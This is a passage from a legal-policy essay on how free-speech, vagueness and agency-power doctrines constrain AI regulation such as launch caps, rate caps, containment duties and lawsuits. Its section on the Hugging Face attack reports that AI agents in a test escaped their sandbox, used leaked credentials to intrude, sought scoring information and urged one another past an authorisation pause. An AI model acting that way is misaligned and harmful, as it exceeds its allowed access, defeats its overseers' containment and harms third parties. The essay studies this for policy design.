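He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter controlled the models themselves and did not mention particular answers, so his second ground does not support it well. An order limited to dangerous answers would fit export law better but would be much harder to defend as content-neutral.

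Export law also has exceptions meant to protect the free flow of information. The Commerce Department's rules don't cover software that is already widely disseminated. Sanctions law, which the president might have used instead, exempts "informational materials".

The department had an export to control only if answering a question releases a model. But in that case, Anthropic had already released Fable to a vast public, and the argument for the first exception looks strong. The government could reply that Anthropic had not disseminated Fable, because people who can only question a model can't copy it or pass it on. But that reply makes it harder to argue that answering a question releases a model. The argument for the exception is weaker for Mythos 5, which wasn't Anthropic's public-facing model.

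No court ruled on the order. Legion Legaltech, a company that had built its platform on Fable, sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order exceeded the export statute. Legion also argued that Fable and its outputs are informational materials. It dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm. The next company to receive such a letter will therefore have no ruling to rely on, and a short order may again end before a judge can review it.

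EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption export rules in the 1990s, argues that export controls on AI models raise the same free-speech problem. It says that people need good software tools to express themselves, and that officials can easily abuse controls they impose without clear standards. It accepts that real dangers may justify limited rules.

The comparison with encryption is imperfect because Bernstein wanted to publish his source code, whereas Anthropic kept its code and weights private and sold answers. EFF's case is therefore stronger on behalf of Fable's users than on behalf of its code. Even the users' claim belongs mainly to people in the United States, since the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. If Anthropic had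 been able to block only foreigners abroad, far fewer people could have complained that the order violated their own rights.

### What a licensing law would need

If Congress gave the Commerce Department clear power to license the most capable models, the licensing requirement could violate the First Amendment even if it ignored content. It could do so if it covered speech and let officials refuse a licence for any reason they liked. Anthropic says it would support a power to block unsafe releases if a statute made the process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

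The strictest rules apply to censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's board of censors, which would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the board's review procedure was unlawful. A board that wants to stop a film must go to court and prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect it. Until a judge rules, the board may hold the film only for a short, fixed period, and the ruling must come quickly. Otherwise exhibitors will give up on lawful films because fighting for them takes too long.

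An official can use a permit to reward friends without ever looking at content. Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor decide which newspapers could put racks on the pavement and add any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down these powers by four votes to three. A newspaper that needs the mayor's permission every year may avoid criticising him, and this would be hard to prove. The Court therefore let the publisher sue without first applying for a permit. It confined this reasoning to licences closely connected with expression, which excludes building permits because they are a poor tool for censorship, even though newspapers need them too.

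*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) is the most useful of these cases for a neutral law. Chicago required permits for park events with more than 50 people, and a group that wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana argued that the city had to follow *Freedman*. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the permits did not depend on what anyone would say. But it held that a neutral permit system must still have standards clear enough for a judge to review a refusal. Chicago's rules allowed the city to refuse only on 13 listed grounds, such as unpaid damage from an earlier event. The city had to give written reasons and decide within 14 days, or 28 if it extended the time.

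A licensing law for AI models should set a deadline for deciding applications, even if the licensing requirement doesn't depend on content. *Thomas* doesn't require a deadline for every content-neutral permit, but without one, an official can refuse an application by never answering it, and a judge has no decision to review.

The Fable letter would fail these requirements if they applied. It did not explain the danger, and Rozenshtein called it "standardless". The August framework may be better, but the public can't check whether it is. Whether the requirements apply depends on a dispute over whether AI outputs are protected speech. If a chatbot's answers are protected, as Barthold believes, a licence to offer one resembles Lakewood's permits. A licence to run a model that only controls factory machines is closer to a building permit.

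A review can sometimes be challenged in court even if it is called voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, and police officers then visited them. The commission could not punish anyone, but the Court treated its notices as unlawful censorship because distributors reasonably took them as threats. OpenAI could make a similar argument about GPT-5.6, since the request came so soon after the order against Anthropic. But it would need more evidence than the timing, because its announcement mentioned a request and no threat, and companies sometimes cooperate because they agree or want government contracts.

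### When officials retaliate

A neutrally worded order is also unlawful if officials issued it to punish someone for speaking. Anthropic claimed such retaliation in an earlier dispute with the Department of Defense, and two courts reached opposite conclusions.

The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued for such limits in public. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and on 26 February Amodei published his refusal. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems, and told military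 contractors to stop doing business with it.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions without the speech. It argued that it would have, because Anthropic's refusal alone made the company a risk.

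Lin found that the record contradicted this. The two restrictions had been in force for two years while the department praised Claude and gave Anthropic a security clearance. In its own memorandum, the department attributed the increased risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials also kept negotiating a contract for days after announcing the punishment, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

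On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic in a parallel case about a designation under a different statute. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas. He agreed that Amodei's advocacy was protected and that the designation harmed the company, but he saw no causal link between them. Anthropic had argued for safety limits since its founding, but the department had still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. Amodei's long essay on the subject in January had brought no reprisal. The department acted only after the company refused the contract term. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", but Katsas thought he was objecting mainly to the refusal.

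One judge joined Katsas. The third, Karen Henderson, thought the statute did not authorise the designation, and she did not decide the speech question. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because since 2018 it had reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

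The dates don't show who is right, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and criticised the government. The breadth of the government's response is better evidence. A department that only wanted an unrestricted model could have bought one from somebody else. Ordering unrelated agencies and contractors to cut ties looks more like punishment. Lin was reviewing those wider orders and the D.C. Circuit a narrower designation, which may explain part of their disagreement.

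The evidence that the Fable order was retaliation is weaker. Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that he had been right to drop Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities. But the warning reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The administration also soon lifted the order, and it asked OpenAI to limit a launch too.

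Developers can claim retaliation whether or not AI outputs are speech. Amodei's essays are speech on any theory, so even a court that agreed with Austin and Levy about outputs would have to hear the claim. The claim is strongest against an order aimed at one company. In *O'Brien*, the Supreme Court refused to treat the motives of some members of Congress as grounds for striking down the draft-card law. A statute that limits every developer's reach is therefore safer from such a claim than a letter to one of them.

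### Testing the launch cap

The launch cap avoids the faults of Lakewood's permits. The statute sets the number, developers don't need permission, and the limit expires automatically after 30 days. If a developer challenged the cap as a prior restraint, a court would more likely treat it as a limit on the time and manner of a launch, because the licensing cases are mainly about officials who can refuse permission, and under the cap no official decides anything.

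That could change if officials helped choose the first million users, as the executive order lets them do with trusted partners. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access before an election and denies it to the other's. Legislators should leave the choice to the operator or require a lottery. An operator might sell the places to its richest customers, which would be unfair, but the government wouldn't be favouring a speaker.

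Listeners have a more serious objection. If a service has 200 million users, the cap lets in one in 200. The woman whose street keeps flooding would probably have to use an older model for a month. She could cite *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), which concerned a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The Supreme Court assumed that the law was content-neutral but struck it down because it cut people off from some of the main places where they learn and argue about public affairs.

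In the TikTok case the Court upheld a law that threatened to remove an app with some 170 million American users. The launch cap takes away much less than that, because older models stay available and the wait is short. The woman's claim would be stronger if only the new model could do what she needed, for example because it was the first to work well in her language.

The state would also have to justify setting the limit at one million users. Its best reason is that a small launch reveals faults before they affect everyone. If a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000 during the first month, a million users would produce about ten cases, enough for an attentive operator to notice. If it harms one in 10 million, the chance of seeing any case is about 10%, and the operator would probably launch to everyone without knowing about the fault. One million is therefore a reasonable limit for catching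 uncommon faults but too low for catching very rare ones.

The cap does little about deliberate misuse, because one skilled hacker among the first million users is enough. It could help attackers by keeping the model from people who repair software, an objection that cybersecurity experts raised against the Fable order, according to EFF. An operator could let those people in first, but the cap wouldn't require it. Sponsors should therefore defend the cap as protection against accidents, because a challenger could show how badly it fits the harm from cyberattacks.

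The statute would have to define what counts as a new model. If every update counted, a developer that updated its model every three weeks would always be subject to the cap. But if updates never counted, a developer could evade the cap by launching a weak model, waiting a month and then replacing it with a strong one. Legislators could borrow the EU's test for modified models, which depends on how much compute the modification takes.

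Operators know how many accounts they have, so counting users is easier than checking their nationality, which Anthropic could not do. But a company like Legion may serve thousands of clients through one account, so the law would have to count end users and require business customers to report how many they serve.

A staged limit might work better than a flat one. The law could allow 1 million users for the first ten days, 10 million for the next ten and 100 million for the ten after that. More people would get the model sooner, and the larger groups would reveal rarer faults before the full launch. Someone challenging the flat limit could argue under *McCullen* that the state should have considered a staged one because it is less burdensome.

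## Whether such limits fit the harms they are meant to prevent

A state that adopts a launch cap, or any of the other sample rules, must show that the rule reduces a real danger without restricting much more speech than necessary, even if a judge agrees that the rule is content-neutral. Lawyers call this match between burden and harm "tailoring."

### What a government has to prove

In *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Congress to rely heavily on prediction. Congress feared that data on TikTok's users could help China track federal employees or find material for blackmail. TikTok didn't seriously dispute how much data it gathered, but said China was unlikely to ask for it. The Court held that Congress may act on a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet used TikTok in this way. It gave extra weight to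 the government's judgment because the case involved national security.

TikTok had also proposed milder measures, such as disclosures to users and limits on data sharing. The Court replied, as it had in *Ward*, that a neutral law need not be the least restrictive option. Officials had spent years negotiating a security agreement with TikTok and concluded that it would not work. The Court also accepted that the law left out other apps that collect similar data, because a legislature may deal with one part of a problem at a time.

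Texas won with less evidence in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Its law requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The U.S. Supreme Court found the state's interest in shielding children important and noted that states have long used age checks. The trial judge had found "more effective and less restrictive" ways to protect children, according to Tech Policy Press. That finding could have defeated the law under strict scrutiny, but the Court applied a less demanding test. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that in 2004 the Court applied the stricter test to a similar federal law and held that law likely unconstitutional.

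*Paxton* is an imperfect fit as a precedent for content-neutral rules. *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content*, published by the free-speech group FIRE, objects that the Texas law picks out websites by their content. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, the milder test, because it thought adults have no right to see material that is obscene for minors without proving their age. That reasoning doesn't help a state defend a rule that delays emails about a dam. The Court also refused Texas's request for rational-basis review, reasoning that intermediate scrutiny helps expose legislatures that use a respectable purpose to disguise censorship.

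Massachusetts lost in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), although its interests were as legitimate as those of Texas. Its law kept most people 35 feet away from abortion clinics for safety and to keep the entrances clear. Eleanor McCullen, who tried to talk women out of abortions, had to call to them from a distance. The evidence of crowding came mainly from one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, yet the law covered every clinic in the state whenever it was open. Massachusetts could not name a prosecution for obstructing a clinic in the previous 17 years, and it had not tried a narrower law against harassment like New York City's. The Court wrote that "the prime objective of the First Amendment is not efficiency" in rejecting the state's argument that a fixed zone was easier to police.

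A numerical cap on AI agents is also attractive because it is easy to police, so *McCullen* is the case that should most worry its sponsors. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court distinguished *McCullen* on the ground that Massachusetts had not considered milder measures that worked elsewhere. Sponsors of a cap therefore need a record of accidents that the cap would have prevented, and an explanation of why milder measures were not enough. A record can be built after a law passes. In the *Turner* cable litigation, the Court sent the case back in 1994 for more evidence that local stations were in danger, and upheld the law in 1997 after receiving it.

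### Four rules and four harms

The table compares the sample rules with four harms legislators might cite. The last column lists the lawful uses each rule would burden most.

| Rule | One answer that helps make a weapon | Mass automated intrusion | Flood of synthetic public comments | Cascade among agents | Lawful uses burdened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies threshold | No effect | Adds duties for very large operators only | No effect, since one agent can write all the comments | Can require an off switch for faults that many copies share | Large research projects and business deployments |
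| Rate cap | No effect | Slows only very fast attacks | Too loose over a long comment period | Slows it | Large mailings, rebooking after a storm |
| Approval rule | No effect | Blocks large payments and deletions but not copying | No effect | Blocks large purchases | Urgent payments, routine removal of data |
| Launch cap | Delays access for most users | Little effect | Little effect | Limits how many users share a new fault | Anyone who needs the new model |

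### One answer that helps make a weapon

Suppose a man with some laboratory training asks a chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily, and the chatbot tells him. Limits on the number of copies or the rate of answers would not prevent this harm, because it takes only one copy of the model and one answer. A rule requiring human approval for actions such as payments or deletions would not apply either, because the chatbot takes no such action.

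A launch cap that limits a service to one million users for its first 30 days could at most delay someone who would misuse a dangerous answer. If 20 of the service's 200 million users would do so, and a lottery filled the first million places, the chance of admitting at least one of them would be about 10%. All 20 would have access after 30 days, so the delay would help only if the developer used it to find and fix the weakness that let the system give such an answer.

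Critics such as Salib conclude that an effective safety law cannot ignore content. They are right about harms that result from what a person learns from an AI system.

Defenders of neutral limits can reply that a legislature may adopt both kinds of rule. It could forbid chatbots to give detailed instructions for weapons capable of mass casualties, and regulate other outputs only by limiting how many actions a system takes. A court that treats outputs as speech would apply strict scrutiny to the ban. But the state would have a compelling interest, and in *Humanitarian Law Project* the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching specific skills to terrorist groups. Federal law already makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that it be used in a violent crime, but that law is of little use against a chatbot's developer, who normally has no such intent.

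A narrow content rule could also work alongside controls on materials. Requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences would put an obstacle in the man's way even after he had his answer, without restricting anyone's speech. A challenger would offer this as a milder alternative to the ban on instructions. The state would answer that some dangerous work doesn't require ordering DNA.

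Content rules also have drawbacks, because a dangerous question and a protective one can look the same. When staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to analyse a cyberattack in July 2026, the safeguards on commercial models blocked them, according to Noqta's *Hugging Face Breached by Autonomous AI Agent* (2026). The staff switched to a model whose weights anyone can download and ran it on their own hardware. A ban on weapon instructions would need an exception for vaccine researchers, and somebody would have to decide who qualifies.

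### The attack on Hugging Face

The attackers at Hugging Face were AI agents belonging to OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing models on hacking exercises inside an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents found a way out, used login credentials others had left exposed online, and broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI. The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

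*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them went on to join the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI scored the exercises. The figures are estimates because some activity was missing from the data and METR, which had people at OpenAI for only six days, had to leave much of the reading to AI systems it describes as often unreliable.

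The rate cap would not have slowed the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Over two and a half days, that is about one action every 12 seconds. The cap allows 10 a second, enough to complete all 17,600 in half an hour. The agents also sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Even if each of those counted as an outside action, the combined average would be about one every four seconds.

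A lower cap could have slowed the agents, but it would also have stopped ordinary business. To spread 17,600 actions over a month, the cap would have to hold an operator below 600 a day. A hotel chain's booking agents could reach that within a few hours. Hugging Face said that agents let an attacker test many more routes and replace failed ones faster. That is an advantage over a human hacker, but the agents did not need thousands of actions a second to gain it.

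The approval rule would probably have made no difference either. It covers large payments and deletions of other people's data, while the agents mostly looked for access and copied things. According to Fortune, every destructive command they sent to Hugging Face's cloud service was a simulation that did not change the data. The launch cap is based on the number of users, so it probably would not have applied to the model behind most of the attack, a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

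Only the threshold on the number of copies might have applied. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the exercises, and if more than 10,000 were running at once, OpenAI would have had to meet whatever extra duties the law imposed. But about 700 agents carried out the attack, so a company that tested only that many could cause the same damage while staying far below the threshold.

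### Limits that would fit a developer's own tests

A rule for tests in sealed environments could set the limit on outside actions at zero, since agents there should take none. The first connection to an outside system would stop the test. A limit of zero is much easier to defend in court than 10 actions a second, because it follows from the purpose of the environment. The rule would not burden a company that deliberately gives its agents internet access for other work.

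OpenAI had already tried to enforce such a limit, and its agents got around it. A legal duty would therefore have to cover how well the barrier works. OpenAI says it is adding separate layers of network controls, so that one failure does not open a path to the internet, and building tools to halt tests quickly. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. A statute could require independent barriers, regular attempts to break them and a shutdown that works within a fixed time.

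A limit on how long agents work alone might also fit. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in the longer it let them work on a problem. A rule could require a person to look at any agent that has made no progress after a set amount of computation. This would weaken the tests, because OpenAI lets agents work for so long to find out the most they can do. A developer that stopped them early might underestimate a dangerous model.

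OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which checks actions that need extra permissions, was not running in these tests. In early experiments, OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tried. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made both estimates itself, after it knew what to look for, but they still suggest that an approval rule for tests should cover attempts to gain access rather than payments.

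These duties would raise few free-speech problems. The agents sent commands to software and messages to other agents, so no person was expecting to read them. A developer could argue that testing is research and that research leads to publications, but a rule requiring a working barrier would not stop the developer from publishing. A court would probably apply rational-basis review.

Anthropic and Meta would owe such duties too. Both have said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Legislators could use these incidents to defend containment rules but not the rate cap, because nothing suggests that the cap would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

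### A flood of public comments

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a regulation. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments about its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had filed under invented names with ordinary software. An AI agent could do the same today and word every comment differently.

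The rate cap is far too loose to prevent this. It would let one operator file almost 52 million comments over a 60-day comment period, and the student's 7.7 million would take nine days. None of the other rules applies, because a single agent can do the work with a model that has been on sale for years.

A stricter rule might let each operator file at most 1,000 comments a day with any one agency. If a patients' association used an AI agent to help 200,000 members describe their own experience of a drug, it could file only 60,000 of their comments in a 60-day comment period. The other 140,000 members would miss the deadline, and they could argue that the state had restricted their speech and their right to petition the government. The rule would also look content-based if its sponsors said they feared the comments would sway the agency.

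Measures milder than a cap fit this harm better. An agency can require commenters to confirm an email address, and a legislature can punish anyone who files in another person's name without permission. Agencies also have to answer arguments rather than count votes, so a million copies of one argument should carry little more weight than one. These measures have limits, because AI can vary the wording of comments to make copies harder to recognise, and confirming addresses won't stop someone who controls thousands of them. Even so, after *McCullen*, a state that imposed a cap without trying them first would have to explain why.

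### Agents that set one another off

The rate cap is most useful when agents react to other agents. Suppose a garbled email causes each agent that receives it to write to two more, and each round takes a second. After 20 rounds the agents are sending more than a million messages a second. If they belong to 1,000 companies, the cap would hold them to 700,000 messages in the first minute and 10,000 a second after that. Traffic would level off instead of doubling every second, and people would have time to find the fault.

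That flow would still amount to 600,000 messages a minute, even though no company exceeded its limit. A shared pause, like the five-second halt that steadied share futures in 2010, would stop the cascade with less disruption, but email has no central exchange that could order one. The state could at least show that the cap reduces the harm, and the burden on other senders would usually be a short delay. Of the four harms, this one gives the state its best argument for the cap.

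A cascade can also spread through a few persuasive messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it recognised that it was not authorised to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A limit on reach that kept the agents apart would have prevented this exchange, but no limit on rate would have.

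### Downloaded models and foreign operators

Any of these limits can fail if the operator ignores it. An operator that runs downloaded weights on its own machines can leave out the software that counts actions. OpenAI expects open models will soon be about as good at hacking as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

A rate cap would barely deter anyone using such a model for hacking. Hackers already risk prison, so a fine for sending too many commands would add little. Operators abroad may have even less to fear. In the TikTok case, Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that criminal penalties for TikTok's American staff would deter China from taking the data, and cited evidence that Chinese agents would not fear penalties in the United States. He also noted that checking compliance might require the government to monitor Americans' data. A law that made every operator prove how many actions its agents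 take could raise the same objection.

Limits that banks and email companies enforce on their own services are harder to ignore, because they work regardless of which model is behind an account or which country the operator is in. Attackers can spread their actions over many accounts, as the agents at Hugging Face did with other people's credentials, but each extra account gives defenders another chance to notice. The First Amendment does not apply if a company sets such a limit itself. Companies that sell access to their models could also check who their customers are, which would make misuse easier to trace but would also make it harder to ask questions anonymously.

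A challenger in court could argue that better security would prevent more harm than a cap. The agents got into Hugging Face through exposed login credentials and software flaws, so the state could require companies to secure their systems without restricting agents' messages. The state could partly answer this with *TikTok*, which allows a neutral law to leave part of a problem unsolved. But a cap that criminals ignore would burden honest mailers' speech without improving security much. Its sponsors should present it as protection against accidents at companies that intend to follow the law. OpenAI was such a company in July, and regulators could easily locate it.

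### Suing after the damage

Instead of setting limits in advance, a state could let companies run their agents as they like and hold them liable for any harm the agents cause. The legislature wouldn't have to choose a numerical limit, and an airline that sent 300 messages a second after a storm would owe nothing if the messages were correct.

California is testing this approach. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and it relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI,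 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The suit is mainly about what agents did, so the First Amendment gives OpenAI little help. The part about misleading promises concerns speech, but false commercial claims have no protection. OpenAI may have stronger free-speech defences in other cases. Boone reports that at least eight states had already sued it over ChatGPT's conversations, accusing the chatbot of giving dangerous medical advice and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. The Florida Attorney General also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance and objects to its "feigned" compassion towards children. A court would have to read the conversations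 to decide whether they caused harm.

Liability is a milder alternative to a neutral cap only for harms that agents cause by acting. When it covers conversations, it can burden speech more than a cap does. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that libel damages can violate the First Amendment just as a criminal law can. A developer that may owe millions for one bad answer has a reason to make its chatbot refuse whole subjects, much as the bookseller in *Smith v. California* would have stocked fewer books. A rate cap delays some messages but gives nobody a reason to avoid a topic.

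Even for those harms, damages may be too small to change what companies do. The agents took limited data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its own customers lost nothing, so compensation for the attack might be modest even though a similar failure could do far more damage. California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total could reach $44 million if a judge counted each of the 17,600 actions as a violation, but it would be almost nothing if the judge counted only one attack or a few false promises. At the other extreme, a failure that cut power to a large city could cost more than the operator owns, and attackers who can't be identified won't pay anything.

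An injunction could prevent further harm before it happens. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed in November, seeks one against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The incidents it lists include an attempt to hack a university library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge who granted the injunction would have to decide how the companies must contain their agents. The judge would then face many of the same questions as a legislature, with help only from the parties' experts.

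In *McCullen*, the Supreme Court favoured court orders against particular wrongdoers over rules for everyone. But an order limiting messages to people would face a slightly stricter standard than a statute. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), the Court held that a content-neutral injunction may burden no more speech than necessary, because a judge's order against one party carries a greater risk of censorship than a statute does. An order about sealed tests would not face that stricter standard, since it would not restrict messages to people.

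A challenger to the rate cap would cite these suits as proof that the state has a milder tool. The state could answer that hacking was illegal and companies could be sued long before July 2026, and the attack still happened. But no court had yet made an AI company pay for what its agents did by themselves, which weakens that answer. If California wins a large judgment and companies improve their containment, a cap will be harder to justify. If the case takes five years, legislators will have a good reason to act before it ends, at least on duties such as working barriers and fast shutdowns. A statute that spelled out those duties would also help the next plaintiff, who could show that a company broke a specific rule instead of arguing about what it should have foreseen.

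## Challenges on vagueness, agency power and federalism, and review in Europe

Legislators could avoid almost all free-speech review of a rate cap by applying it only to payments, deletions and other commands that software reads. A company could still argue that the cap's wording is too vague, or that an agency changed the limit without authority. If a single state adopted the cap, the company could also argue that the state was regulating business beyond its borders, and Congress could override the state's cap.

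### What notice a law must give

Courts strike down a law as void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it however they like. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and annoy passers-by. Nobody could know in advance what would annoy a stranger, and the police could arrest whichever groups they disliked. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court said it is more lenient with business regulations because a company can study the rules and ask the regulator what they mean. It added that a law is less likely to be vague if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing.

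Suppose a state required a person to supervise any "highly autonomous" agent. Researchers could not settle on one level of autonomy for ChatGPT Agent, so its operator could hardly know whether the law applied. But a law can be clear without numbers. In *Kovacs*, the Court accepted "loud and raucous" because people use those words every day and know roughly what they mean, while "highly autonomous" has no settled meaning yet.

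A limit of 10 outside actions a second is much clearer only if the statute defines what counts as an action. It would have to say whether a mailing to 500 people is one action or 500, where to count actions, and which accounts belong to one operator. It should also name a counting method that operators can rely on, since an honest operator may otherwise get a different total from the regulator's.

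The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, combines precise and vague wording. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But its definition of catastrophic risk includes certain crimes that a model commits "without meaningful human oversight". If a reviewer approves a payment every ten seconds, it is hard to say whether that oversight is meaningful. The phrase causes limited trouble in a definition of the risks a company must study, but it would be much easier to challenge as vague if a company owed a fine whenever its oversight fell short.

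### Who may change the number

Legislators who expect a number to go out of date may want an agency to update it. A federal agency has only the powers Congress gave it, and two recent Supreme Court decisions make judges less willing to find such powers in broad or unclear wording.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned a plan that pushed coal plants to produce less electricity or subsidise cleaner sources. The Environmental Protection Agency said this was a "best system of emission reduction", which the Clean Air Act let it choose. The Court applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The three dissenting justices objected that Congress uses broad words so that agencies can deal with problems it did not foresee.

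In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishers challenged a rule that made them pay for federal observers on their boats. For 40 years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's reading persuasive, for example because it is thorough and consistent over time.

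In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) have no doubt that licensing AI models would be a major question, and they find no agency with the power to do it. Even President Biden's order on large training runs relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defence. Nobody challenged the order before President Trump revoked it, so its legal basis remains untested. A cap on automated payments is a smaller matter than a licence for every frontier model, but an agency would be taking a serious risk if it relied on a general duty to "promote safe AI" as its authority to impose such a cap.

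An explicit grant of authority removes most of that risk. Even under *Loper Bright*, Congress may leave a decision to an agency, in which case judges check whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. The FRONTIER Act contains such a grant, but it would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce only raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, not lower them. If more efficient training methods produced a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold to cover it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the Commission raise or lower its compute thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve.

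Even with a clear grant of authority, the agency would have to explain why it chose a particular limit. Courts set aside rules that are "arbitrary and capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important part of the problem. An agency that set a limit of 10 actions a second without considering that airlines may need more after a storm would probably lose in court.

Updating a number also takes time. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can spend up to 90 days reviewing a proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. At the pace Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the compute needed for a given level of performance would halve in about that time. Mark and Scher want Congress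 to exempt AI licensing rules from most of these steps, but an agency would learn about the airline through public comments. Congress could instead let the agency change a number immediately, within a range set by statute, and take comments before the change becomes permanent.

These federal doctrines don't govern state agencies. California's SB 53 also avoids the problem they raise, because the Department of Technology only recommends new definitions and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

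### When a developer has a right to a hearing

Due process also limits how the government may take away a person's property or liberty, but a general law normally requires no individual hearings. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%, and the Supreme Court held that the state did not have to hear each owner first. The same reasoning applies to the rate cap and the launch cap, which would bind every operator alike. A company has a better claim to a hearing when an official refuses it a licence or shuts down its model.

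To make that claim, the company needs an interest that the law protects. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university did not renew a lecturer's one-year contract and gave no reason. He lost because he had only hoped to stay, and the contract promised him nothing after the year ended. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), by contrast, a Georgia clergyman already had a driving licence, which he needed to reach his rural congregations. After a child rode her bicycle into his car, the state was going to suspend his licence because he was uninsured, unless he deposited money to cover her claim. The Court held that Georgia first had to consider whether he was likely to be at fault.

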